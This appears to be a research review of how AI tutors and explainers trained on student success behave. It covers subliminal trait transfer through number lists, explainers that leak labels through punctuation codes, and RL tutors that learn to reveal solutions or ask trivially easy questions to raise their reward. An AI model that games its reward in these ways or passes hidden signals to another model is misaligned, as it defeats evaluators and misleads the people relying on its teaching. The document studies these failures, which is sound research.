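People took no part in the networks' training, so they are a good test of whether an example has an ordinary meaning. Milli and colleagues recruited 60 people online to learn the concepts in which lines cluster around two lengths. Half saw two random lines from each concept, and half saw two lines chosen by the teacher that had trained on a frozen student. Everyone then rated how likely each of five test lines was to belong to the concept. An answer counted as correct only if the person rated the two lines of typical length high and the other three low.

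People taught by the network got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for those who saw random lines. Someone who rated the lines at random would get about 3%. The best person in the taught group got 70%, and the best in the other group got 20%.

In the second test, 80 people learned ten picture concepts and sorted new pictures by whether they fitted. The taught group sorted 76% correctly and the other group 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither teacher taught people nearly as well as it taught its own student network.

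Milli and colleagues think this is because people came with different expectations about the concepts. Many seemed to assume that each group of lines had a single typical length. Someone who assumes this and sees lines of length 4 and 20 will conclude that a line of length 12 very likely belongs, although it is one of the least likely to. The student network never made this mistake because it had trained only on concepts with two typical lengths. With pictures, people paid too much attention to colour. So freezing a student prevents a code, but the lessons still fit that student's assumptions, which a person may not share.

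The researchers did not show people any examples from jointly trained teachers, so the experiment did not measure how much worse people would learn from a private code. A point outside a rectangle would probably teach them nothing useful about the rectangle.

### A preference passed on through numbers

These small networks had to build their codes from nothing. Two copies of the same large language model already share billions of internal settings, so one can respond to patterns in the other's text that mean nothing to a reader. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of effect and called it subliminal learning.

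In the basic experiment, researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. A control student trains on numbers from a copy that had no such instruction. When the researchers ask both students questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", the student trained on the owl teacher's numbers often names owls far more than the control does.

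Cloud and colleagues obtained their main results through an OpenAI service that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, with 10,000 number lists per teacher, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger one for politicians. With the model Qwen, a student trained on a Trump-admiring teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student.

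The effect is uneven, however. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named that animal less often than the control did. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of its evaluations, another answer gained more probability than the teacher's own trait. For instance, a teacher told to prefer emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

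Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish a trait-carrying teacher's number lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a reader would be unlikely to find the preference in the numbers.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that if a student starts from the same settings as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

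A model with only two settings, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both start at 0. The model answers questions about numbers with *a + b* and questions about animals with *b*.

1. Someone trains one copy, the teacher, to answer 1 to the animal question. This raises *b* to 1, so the teacher now also answers 1 to the number question.
2. A second copy, the student, trains to match the teacher's answer about numbers. Both settings affect that answer equally, so ordinary training raises them equally and stops when each is 1/2.
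3. The student's answer about animals has gone from 0 to 1/2, although its training data contained no animals.

Suppose a different model also answers the number question with *a + b* but answers the animal question with *a − b*. After the same training, both its settings are 1/2, so its answer about animals is still 0. Training on the numbers transfers the preference only to a model whose two answers depend on the settings in the same way.

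The theorem concerns the direction of one small step. It doesn't guarantee that a student will show a visible preference after thousands of steps, and some students don't. It also doesn't prove that models with different starting points can never influence each other in this way.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal even when the two come from different models, but the effect is usually much weaker. They used Pythia, a family of small language models trained under controlled conditions, and counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were affected, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different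 initial settings and had read their original training data in a different order, 19% were affected, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The difference was smaller in another family, OLMo, where the medians were 9.6 and 2.5 points.

The advantage of a shared model also depends on what the student learns from. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of learning from the teacher's text. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one. The probabilities contain much more information than the text, including the probability of the animal's name at each point.

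Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, gave models a preference for a chosen animal without using a teacher. They trained the models on random numbers, leaving out those they calculated would push the model away from that animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random starting points, so there is no general number code for "elephant" that a person could learn.

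### One direction, or a side effect of the training method?

In 2026 researchers proposed several explanations for how the preference gets into the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that most of the preference passes to the student as a single direction in the network's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to those activations to push the model toward a behaviour, such as talking about cats.

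The researchers measured the average change that the cat instruction makes to the teacher's activations. They then removed the instruction and added this change directly while the teacher wrote its numbers, and students still picked up the preference. When the researchers kept the instruction but cancelled the change, students picked up almost none of it. Training also shifted the student's own activations in a similar direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the effect.

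This account can explain why some traits fail to transfer. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector to Qwen never made it name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. But Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction doesn't explain everything, since part of the cat preference remained after they removed that direction.

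Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to how researchers train the student. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power because it leaves a model's original settings alone and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of settings. The team found that preferences transferred best at middling ranks, less well at low and high ones, and not at all when they adjusted the whole model.

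This pattern depended on the size of the training steps. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the step size for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred preferences best. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully trained student, in which every setting could change, named it 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with full training in Pythia.

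So LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that restrictions on training favour simple changes to the student, and that a liking for cats is a simple change. They have only preliminary results for more complicated traits. If they are right, the two explanations are compatible, because a shift in one direction is about the simplest change possible.

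Nief and colleagues also report a finding that doesn't depend on step size in this way. A Qwen student trained and tested with its usual opening instruction named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers. When it was tested without that instruction, the figure never rose above 13.1%. The preference depended partly on words that appeared in every training example, so a test without those words could miss it.

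Transfer can also fail because of how the student is trained, not only because of the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for an instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of number lists. In 18 of 20 searches, the instruction they found named the teacher's animal. Their method also recovered the trait from some data sets that had no effect on the student. If a student shows no preference after training, that is therefore weak evidence that its training data carried none.

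### When the trait is a skill

For a teacher rewarded for its student's accuracy, it matters more whether unrelated text can pass on a skill than whether it can pass on a liking for cats, which wouldn't help the student on a test. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed any exchange with words related to counting letters or spelling. They trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

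The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. In a second version, the researchers trained only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and the teacher scored 95.2% and its student 59.8%. The best steering vector they could find raised accuracy only to 48.8%, so a push in one direction at one layer doesn't reproduce the whole skill.

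The student answered correctly more than twice as often as before, without help, on 3,300 test questions that were all new to it. The teaching was successful by the usual measure, but the lessons contained no instruction in counting letters.

The original model could already count letters to some extent, and a completely new skill was harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task the student could not have seen before. When a student learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. When the student learned only from the teacher's written words, its predictions explained none of the variation. A tutor that communicates in text may therefore strengthen an existing skill through this channel more easily than it can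 create a new one.

### A tutor and a simulated student from the same model

None of these experiments shows a trained tutor using such a channel. The researchers gave the teachers a trait or skill through instruction, further training or steering, but never rewarded them for what the student did afterwards, so the transfer was a side effect.

Rewarding a tutor for its student's accuracy could lead the tutor to develop a private code. Suppose the tutor and its simulated student start as copies of one model, and the student trains on each lesson before taking the test. The letter-counting result shows that text can raise such a student's score without explaining the subject. Reinforcement learning would make that kind of text more likely whenever it earned a higher reward than an explanation. Good explanations might work better and be easier to discover, so experiments are needed to find out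 whether a tutor would learn to write such text in practice.

The mathematics tutors described earlier taught a frozen student, whose settings never changed and who could only read the lesson before answering. The theorem doesn't apply to such a student, and the experiments on number lists don't show what one would do. If a tutor exploited such a student's quirks, that would be a separate effect.

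A designer who does train the student can reduce the risk by choosing one with a different starting point than the teacher's. When Tang and colleagues paired a Pythia model with one of another size from the same family, the median increase among affected students was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for identical models. The designer could also test whether the finished lessons still work on an unrelated model.

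That check is less conclusive for lessons in ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between different models through answers to everyday instructions, even after filters had removed every explicit mention of it. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the wording, which human readers could often detect. If a second model also succeeds with a lesson, the lesson may explain the subject, or both models may just be responding to the same hint.

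This channel doesn't work on people, because a human pupil doesn't share a starting model with the tutor or learn by adjusting a copy of the tutor's settings. There is no reason to expect someone who read all 11,000 of the letter-counting teacher's answers to get better at counting letters. If a tutor's success in training depended partly on this channel, that part would not carry over to human pupils.

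## Explanations that give away the answer

The student that learned to count letters did so from text on other subjects. A code can be much simpler if the student can still see the lesson during the test. Researchers encountered this problem around 2020, when they began to score explanations of AI systems by what a student could do with them.

Suppose one program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a second program explains each label by highlighting a few words. The explanations are meant to teach a student how the first program labels reviews. A student who has learned this should be able to predict the program's label for a review, even when that label is wrong. Researchers call this simulatability, and usually measure it as the student's accuracy at predicting the program's answers with the explanations, minus the student's accuracy without them.

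### A full stop for yes and a comma for no

In the simplest version of the test, the student reads an explanation and then predicts the answer it explains. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an explainer that can get full marks by highlighting a full stop when a review's label is positive and a comma when it is negative. Testing on new reviews doesn't expose this code, because the explainer sends a new signal with each one.

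This has happened in practice. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) reports that explainers trained directly on the student's predictions sometimes highlighted only punctuation or very common words.

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer together with a simple reader program. To try to block such codes, they banned common words from the explanations and, by the end of training, let the explainer see the label it was explaining only 20% of the time. Then they showed people the words the explainer had chosen.

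On film reviews, the reader program recovered 98.5% of the labels and people recovered 96.75%, from fewer than three words on average. On the other task, deciding how two sentences are related (for example, whether the second contradicts the first), the program recovered 93.5% of the answers and people only 58%. People did better with all nine explainers that had not trained with the reader, recovering 66% to 79%. A word like "dreadful" means the same to everyone, but on the harder task the program apparently found information in the words that people could not see.

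### The leakage-adjusted score

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the explanation in view and changed the way they calculated the score. Their student, a language model, predicts each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, it leaks the answer. They sort the explanations into those that leak and those that don't, measure the benefit in each group, and average the two:

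> adjusted score = ½ × (benefit when the explanation leaks + benefit when it doesn't)

The benefit is the student's accuracy with the question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. The two groups count equally, however many explanations each contains. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Explanations | Number | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Benefit |
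|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the answer | 900 | 540 (60%) | 900 (100%) | +40 points |
| Don't leak it | 100 | 60 (60%) | 22 (22%) | −38 points |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 922 (92.2%) | +32.2 points |

The raw benefit is 32.2 points. The explanations raise the student's accuracy by 40 points when they give the answer away but lower it by 38 points when they don't, so the adjusted score, which averages the two effects, is (40 − 38) / 2, or 1 point.

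Hase and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the student predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given the explanations those people had written. But the adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the people.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault in itself. For example, it would be hard to explain why overtired marathon runners suffer from exhaustion without giving away that the answer is "exhaustion". Using their student model, they estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on sentence pairs.

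Their method of detecting leaks also missed many. Three of the researchers played the student on 600 cases, and they could read the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the program had classed as not leaking. When crowdworkers rated explanations for quality, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Training a teacher on such ratings would therefore also reward leaking.

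### What averaging the groups conceals

In the invented example, the adjusted score is low only because the 100 explanations that didn't leak were harmful. If their benefit had been zero, the score would have been 20 points, even though only the leaked answers helped the student.

Pruthi and colleagues object to the averaging for this kind of reason. If every explanation leaks, as when an explainer always uses the full-stop code, the second group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the exception counts as much as all the others together, and the score can be high.

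*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) compared an explainer that saw everything relevant to a case with one that saw only the answer. The second explainer could not have described how the model reached its answer, because it had no access to the case. Its explanations still had a higher adjusted score, 0.068 compared with 0.047 for the fully informed explainer.

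### Training explanations for the adjusted score

Hase and colleagues also tried training explainers to do well on their measure. The adjusted score itself is unsuitable for the usual training methods, so they used a substitute:

> reward = α × P(answer, given question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer, given explanation alone)

P is the probability that the student assigns to the model's actual answer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The explainer is rewarded when its explanation helps the student predict that answer and penalized when the explanation alone is enough to predict it. The student and the explainer were trained at the same time.

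The results were weak. For one explainer on the common-sense questions, the share of explanations that leaked fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, and the adjusted score rose from −1.3 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant. Across two explainers and two sets of questions, only one of the four changes in score was significant, and that score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so those explanations were still harmful by this measure. These figures come from the more stable of two training methods. The other, reinforcement learning, was erratic, and the score that had started at −1.3 fell to −9.2.

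Hase and colleagues also warn that training the two together may widen the gap between how programs and people interpret an explanation. That would fit Treviso and Martins' results on sentence pairs.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues solve the problem by letting the student see explanations only while it is learning. They compare the student to a university applicant who studies old applications, along with the committee's decisions and reasons, and then has to predict the decision on a new application without seeing the reasons. A reason that only encodes "accepted" doesn't help the applicant, who already knows the outcome of the old case.

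In the main experiment, the teacher was a program that labelled film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Various methods highlighted the 10% of words that supposedly mattered most to each label. A student program trained on the reviews, labels and highlights, and was penalised for paying attention to words outside the highlights. It then predicted the teacher's labels on new reviews without highlights. The researchers also included a method that deliberately encoded the label by highlighting the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one.

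| Highlights seen during training | Accuracy after 1,000 reviews | Accuracy after 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| The code | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| LIME, a popular explanation method | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients, another method | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| The teacher's own attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

If the student had seen the highlights during the test, the code would have earned a perfect score. Without them, the code made the student worse, because it had drawn attention to the start of every review. Useful highlights helped by only two or three points. In a separate test, people supplied both the labels and the highlights, and the highlights raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% after 600 reviews.

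Withholding explanations during testing stops the teacher from using them to pass on individual answers, but explanations seen in training could still reveal how the whole teacher works. Pruthi and colleagues point out that an explanation could list all of the teacher's internal settings, and a student that copied them would predict the teacher's answers perfectly. They therefore allow only formats that people can read, and they test several kinds of student.

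They also tested 30 people. Each person read 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the program's labels on another 20 without them. People who had seen random highlights averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no evidence that the highlights that helped programs also helped people. Forty examples may be too few for anyone to learn a program's habits.

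Fernandes and colleagues trained an explainer for this stricter test. A student that learned from 500 film reviews without explanations matched the teacher on 81.7% of new reviews. The best existing explanation method raised this to 84.8%, and the trained explainer raised it to 91.5%. The trained explainer's highlights also agreed better with the words people had marked as important.

Here the explainer and student trained together, as they had in the rectangle game, where this produced a code. But this explainer could only adjust how much weight to give each of the 48 parts, or heads, of the teacher's attention layers, so it had little room to invent a code.

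### Predicting the answer to a different question

Another way to make leaking harder is to show the explanation but change the question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. A model answered the first question and explained its answer. A second model, the judge, predicted the first model's answer to the other question. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the judge's accuracy, across three models.

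| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

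Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it gave the judge about the passage. Reasoning written by the model Llama added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models' answers. The difference suggests the reasoning also contains something specific to Llama. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise reports that models' explanations of themselves contain information an outside observer could not supply.

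Hong and Roth then repeated the comparison using Pruthi and colleagues' method. They trained a small student on a model's answers, with or without explanations, and tested it without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning gave consistent gains. For explanations that named influential sentences or words, success with the judge came with little or no success in training the student, and greater success with the judge sometimes came with less success in training. A highlighted sentence can help a reader with one question about a passage without teaching how the model answers other questions. The evidence for this disagreement between the two tests is thin, since each correlation rests on three models and two closely related measures of accuracy.

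In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used a changed-question test as a reward. They added a hint to a two-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what it would have answered without the hint. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. On sentence pairs, the second model went from detecting 12% of hint-driven answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

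In one question, the user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but that it was changing its answer to match the user's view.

The skill was narrow, though. Training hardly helped with hints that an answer was wrong. On ordinary changed questions, accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four question sets the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to guess, even without the reasoning. A model that teaches students to predict its own answers can raise their scores by becoming more predictable.

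In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rule for a whole category of requests without seeing the response that would be used to score the rule, so the model could not encode a particular answer in it. Before training, the model said it would not respond to requests that invoked discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers rewarded rules that matched the model's actual responses, and an outside model's success at predicting refusals from the rules rose from 36% to 92%. Accurate rules can still describe bad behaviour. Pres and colleagues note that a model would be easy to predict if it refused every request containing the word "bomb".

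### Explanations trained on people's decisions

In both projects, the students were language models. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used data from people and rewarded correct decisions about the world instead of correct predictions about a model. Volunteers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanation listed features to look for but gave no verdict.

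The researchers first collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 people who saw explanations from ordinary language models. These people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers used the judgments to build a simulated student, then trained a language model to write explanations that made this student more likely to answer correctly. The simulated student was a rough guide to what helped people, identifying the more helpful of two explanations of the same text about 64% of the time, counting ties as half right.

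In a new randomized experiment, people who read the trained explanations were right 63.8% of the time, over 8 points better than with any alternative, including training on people's preferences. In a second task, identifying a political speaker's party, accuracy reached 61.7%, more than 10 points higher than with explanations from a model that was only prompted.

These gains are real, but people could see the explanations when they decided. Language models are good at telling AI writing from human writing, so a trained explainer can list signs of AI writing mainly when an AI wrote the text. Before training, the explanations tended to list signs of human writing whoever wrote the text, and training reduced that bias. A reader who simply follows the trained explainer's list will make better decisions without getting better at recognizing AI writing. Testing the same readers on new texts without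 the lists would show how much they had learned.

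## Language-model tutors rewarded when the student solves the tutored problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a mathematics tutor, which later researchers call TutorRL, with a student that could also see the lesson during the test. The test was the problem the tutor and student had just discussed, so the tutor could succeed by giving the answer away. How often it did so depended on how heavily the researchers penalized giving away answers.

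### A conversation, then a test on the same problem

The researchers chose problems that had a single numerical answer and that the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved in 1% to 60% of attempts. They used 10,000 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. The student solved about 25% on its own. The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small language model, which solved 66%. The tutor received each problem without the solution, along with an instruction never to reveal the answer.

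The student opened about half of the conversations with an attempt at the problem, and the tutor opened the rest. The student was told to let the tutor guide it and that there would be a test at the end. After each conversation, the student wrote eight complete solutions, and the tutor's score for student success was the share that ended in the right answer.

Giving the student the answer is the easiest way to raise this score. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the student gets each one right 80% of the time. The student then solves the whole problem in 33% of attempts. A tutor that guides the student has to find a weak step and explain it well enough to fix it. Even if the student then always gets that step right, its success rate rises only to 41%. A tutor that writes out the solution only has to solve the problem, because the student can then copy the answer.

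Training strengthens this habit because conversations in which the tutor happens to state the right answer tend to receive the highest rewards. The instruction not to reveal the answer doesn't prevent this, because disobeying it doesn't lower the tutor's score for student success.

### How large the penalty has to be

The researchers therefore had a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judge every conversation. It checked twice whether the tutor had given too much away and twice whether the tutoring was concise, natural and mostly left to the student. A single rejection triggered the penalty:

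> reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if the judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The researchers set λ, the weight of the penalty. Suppose the student solves 50% of problems after guidance, which the judge always accepts, and 90% after telling. If the judge catches every case of telling, the average reward for telling is 0.9 − λ, which exceeds the 0.5 for guidance only when λ is below 0.4. If the judge catches 30% of cases, the average reward for telling is 0.9 − 0.3λ, which exceeds 0.5 until λ reaches about 1.33. If the tutor finds a form of telling that the judge accepts, no value of λ will stop it.

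The researchers trained tutors with several weights and used Gemma3-27B, a judge from another model family, to measure leakage. The table shows the results on the 500 evaluation problems.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
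| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Rewarded only for satisfying the judge | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The student's success rate rose to roughly 60%, close to the 66% of problems the tutor could solve before training. One would expect this if the student mostly copied the tutor's answers, including the wrong ones.

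With λ at 0.5, leakage fell by 64 points but the student's gain fell by only about five. The tutor may have found guidance that worked almost as well as telling the student the solution, or ways to reveal the solution that the judge didn't count as leakage. Testing the student on the same problem with the conversation in view can't distinguish these explanations. Macina and colleagues later compared this tutor with others on new problems, with the tutors' words hidden.

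Leakage didn't fall steadily as the penalty rose, so some differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance in training. Low leakage also doesn't prove that a tutor teaches well. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model specialized for tutoring, leaked the solution in 0.9% of conversations, but the student's success rose by only 4.3 points.

The researchers checked whether learning to tutor had made the tutor itself worse at mathematics. They tested a stricter version, in which any rejection replaced the whole reward with a fixed penalty. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.1% on grade-school word problems and from 75.4% to 73.6% on competition problems. On a separate tutoring benchmark, problem-solving accuracy fell further, from 87% to 79% for the tutor with λ at 0.75 and to 83% for the one with λ at 1.25. The trained tutors were also no better at locating students' mistakes, scoring 0.35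 or 0.36 compared with 0.39 before training. They were rewarded for right answers and acceptable conversations, and apparently they could produce both without getting better at diagnosing mistakes.

### What counts as telling

The judge's instructions prohibited the tutor from giving the full answer at the start, revealing all the key steps in one message, or working through the whole solution without involving the student. They allowed it to confirm correct reasoning, correct mistakes and clarify ideas gradually. A tutor can follow these rules and still do most of the reasoning by splitting the solution into steps and asking the student for the arithmetic. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with low penalties did this, asking questions as simple as "2+3=?".

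The paper's example of good guidance, from the tutor with λ at 0.75, shows how hard good guidance is to judge. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9, and the student must work out what the answer should have been. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor explained that the original number must be 9² and asked the student to calculate it. When the student replied "81", the tutor said that 81 was the correct answer to the problem, added that "we're not giving the answer away", and asked for the answer again. The student repeated 81, and the tutor congratulated the student.

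The tutor had supplied the only idea in the conversation and stated a wrong final answer. The conversation would have earned no reward for student success. But the judge's instructions didn't include a correct solution, so the judge could pass a wrong lesson taught in the style of a good one.

Macina and colleagues set a stricter rule. A tutor that left the student only trivial work counted as giving the solution away, and it could not earn a positive reward however high the student's score. Judges can still disagree about how to apply a strict definition. In Kadir's *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026), three language models checked the same 599 tutor replies for leakage, which was defined to include giving the decisive calculation. At least two models flagged 181 replies (30%), while at least one flagged 392 (65%).

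### A reward for the next correct answer

A designer can also reward a tutor after each message. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each possible message by whether the student would probably answer the tutor's question correctly in the next turn:

> score = w × P(next answer is correct) + (1 − w) × teaching score

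A program trained on earlier tutoring conversations estimated the probability, P. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the teaching score after checking six points, such as whether the message identified the student's error and withheld the final answer. The two parts counted equally because w was 0.5.

The researchers collected candidate messages from human tutors and three language models, paired better ones with worse ones, and trained a small model to prefer the better message in each pair. The trained tutor's messages had an average predicted success of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its teaching score was 9.37 out of 10, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

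One conversation shows how it achieved this. The student had to calculate Chloe's profit on 50 dozen strawberries, which she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 a half dozen. After the student made a mistake, GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked for the total. The predicted chance of a correct reply to this message was 0.59. The trained tutor instead asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance was 0.84. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave both messages full marks for teaching.

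Asking smaller questions can be good teaching, and here the trained tutor left more of the work to the student than GPT-4o did. But the tutor now writes the test question as well as the lesson, so it can raise its reward by asking easier questions. A student can answer a series of these without ever deciding what to do next. Scarlatos and colleagues report that most of their tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic, but they didn't test whether the student could solve the original problem afterwards.

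The improvement from 0.49 to 0.65 also comes from the same program that supplied the training reward, and no real students took part. Two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply, and on average they put the trained tutor first. But their rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Training with a poor simulated student can make a tutor worse. When Yang and colleagues trained their chess tutor with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, human players found more misleading factual errors in its advice than in that of a tutor without reinforcement learning.

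### Teachers that start with the solution

A tutor that has to solve a problem before explaining it is limited by its own ability. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, removed this limit by giving their teacher both the problem and its solution. The teacher, a small Qwen model, wrote an explanation connecting the two. A student model then read the problem and the explanation, and the researchers measured the probability the student assigned to the words of the solution.

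The teacher could have earned this reward simply by copying the solution into the explanation, since a language model readily repeats text it has just read. The researchers therefore subtracted a second term:

> reward = fit − 3 × surprise

Fit is the average logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each word of the solution. To calculate surprise, the researchers compare the teacher's and student's predictions for each word of the explanation. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the problem and the explanation up to that point. If the teacher is nearly certain of the next word and the student gives it probability p, the surprise is about ln(1/p).

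Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and each calculation counts as a single word. If the teacher goes straight to 408 and the student gives that number a probability of 1 in 100, the surprise is 4.6. The teacher could instead write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. If the student gives each of these steps a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only about 0.1 per step. Skipping steps lowers the reward because it makes what comes next harder for the student to predict.

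Both terms also give a small weight to the worst single word, which is the least probable word of the solution in one term and the most surprising word of the explanation in the other. With an average alone, many easy words could mask a large jump. When Cetin and colleagues removed these additions, the teacher wrote much longer explanations full of repetition.

After training, the teacher explained about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and new students trained on those explanations. The students then answered new questions without help, which made this test of the teacher much harder to pass by copying. The table gives their average score on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

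| Explanations the student trained on | Smaller student (7 billion parameters) | Larger student (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| The trained teacher's | 49.5% | 73.2% |
| The same, without the additions for the worst word | 47.4% | – |
| The same, without the surprise term | 34.1% | – |

Without the surprise term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its student did worse than one with no extra training. With the term, the reward predicted how well students would learn. Before training the teacher, Cetin and colleagues had it write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and the student's later scores was above 0.89.

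The lead over DeepSeek-R1's explanations is modest. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer on it accounts for 1.1 points of the 2.9-point lead with the smaller student. Sakana AI, the company where the researchers worked, reports the results as 26.3% and 18.9%, but these figures match the relative improvements over the untrained student, not test scores.

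The teacher and the smaller student also started from the same model, which is when unrelated text can pass on traits and skills. This might explain some of the smaller student's gain, but it is less likely to explain the larger student's 20-point gain, because that student started from a different model.

### Leakage when students press for the answer

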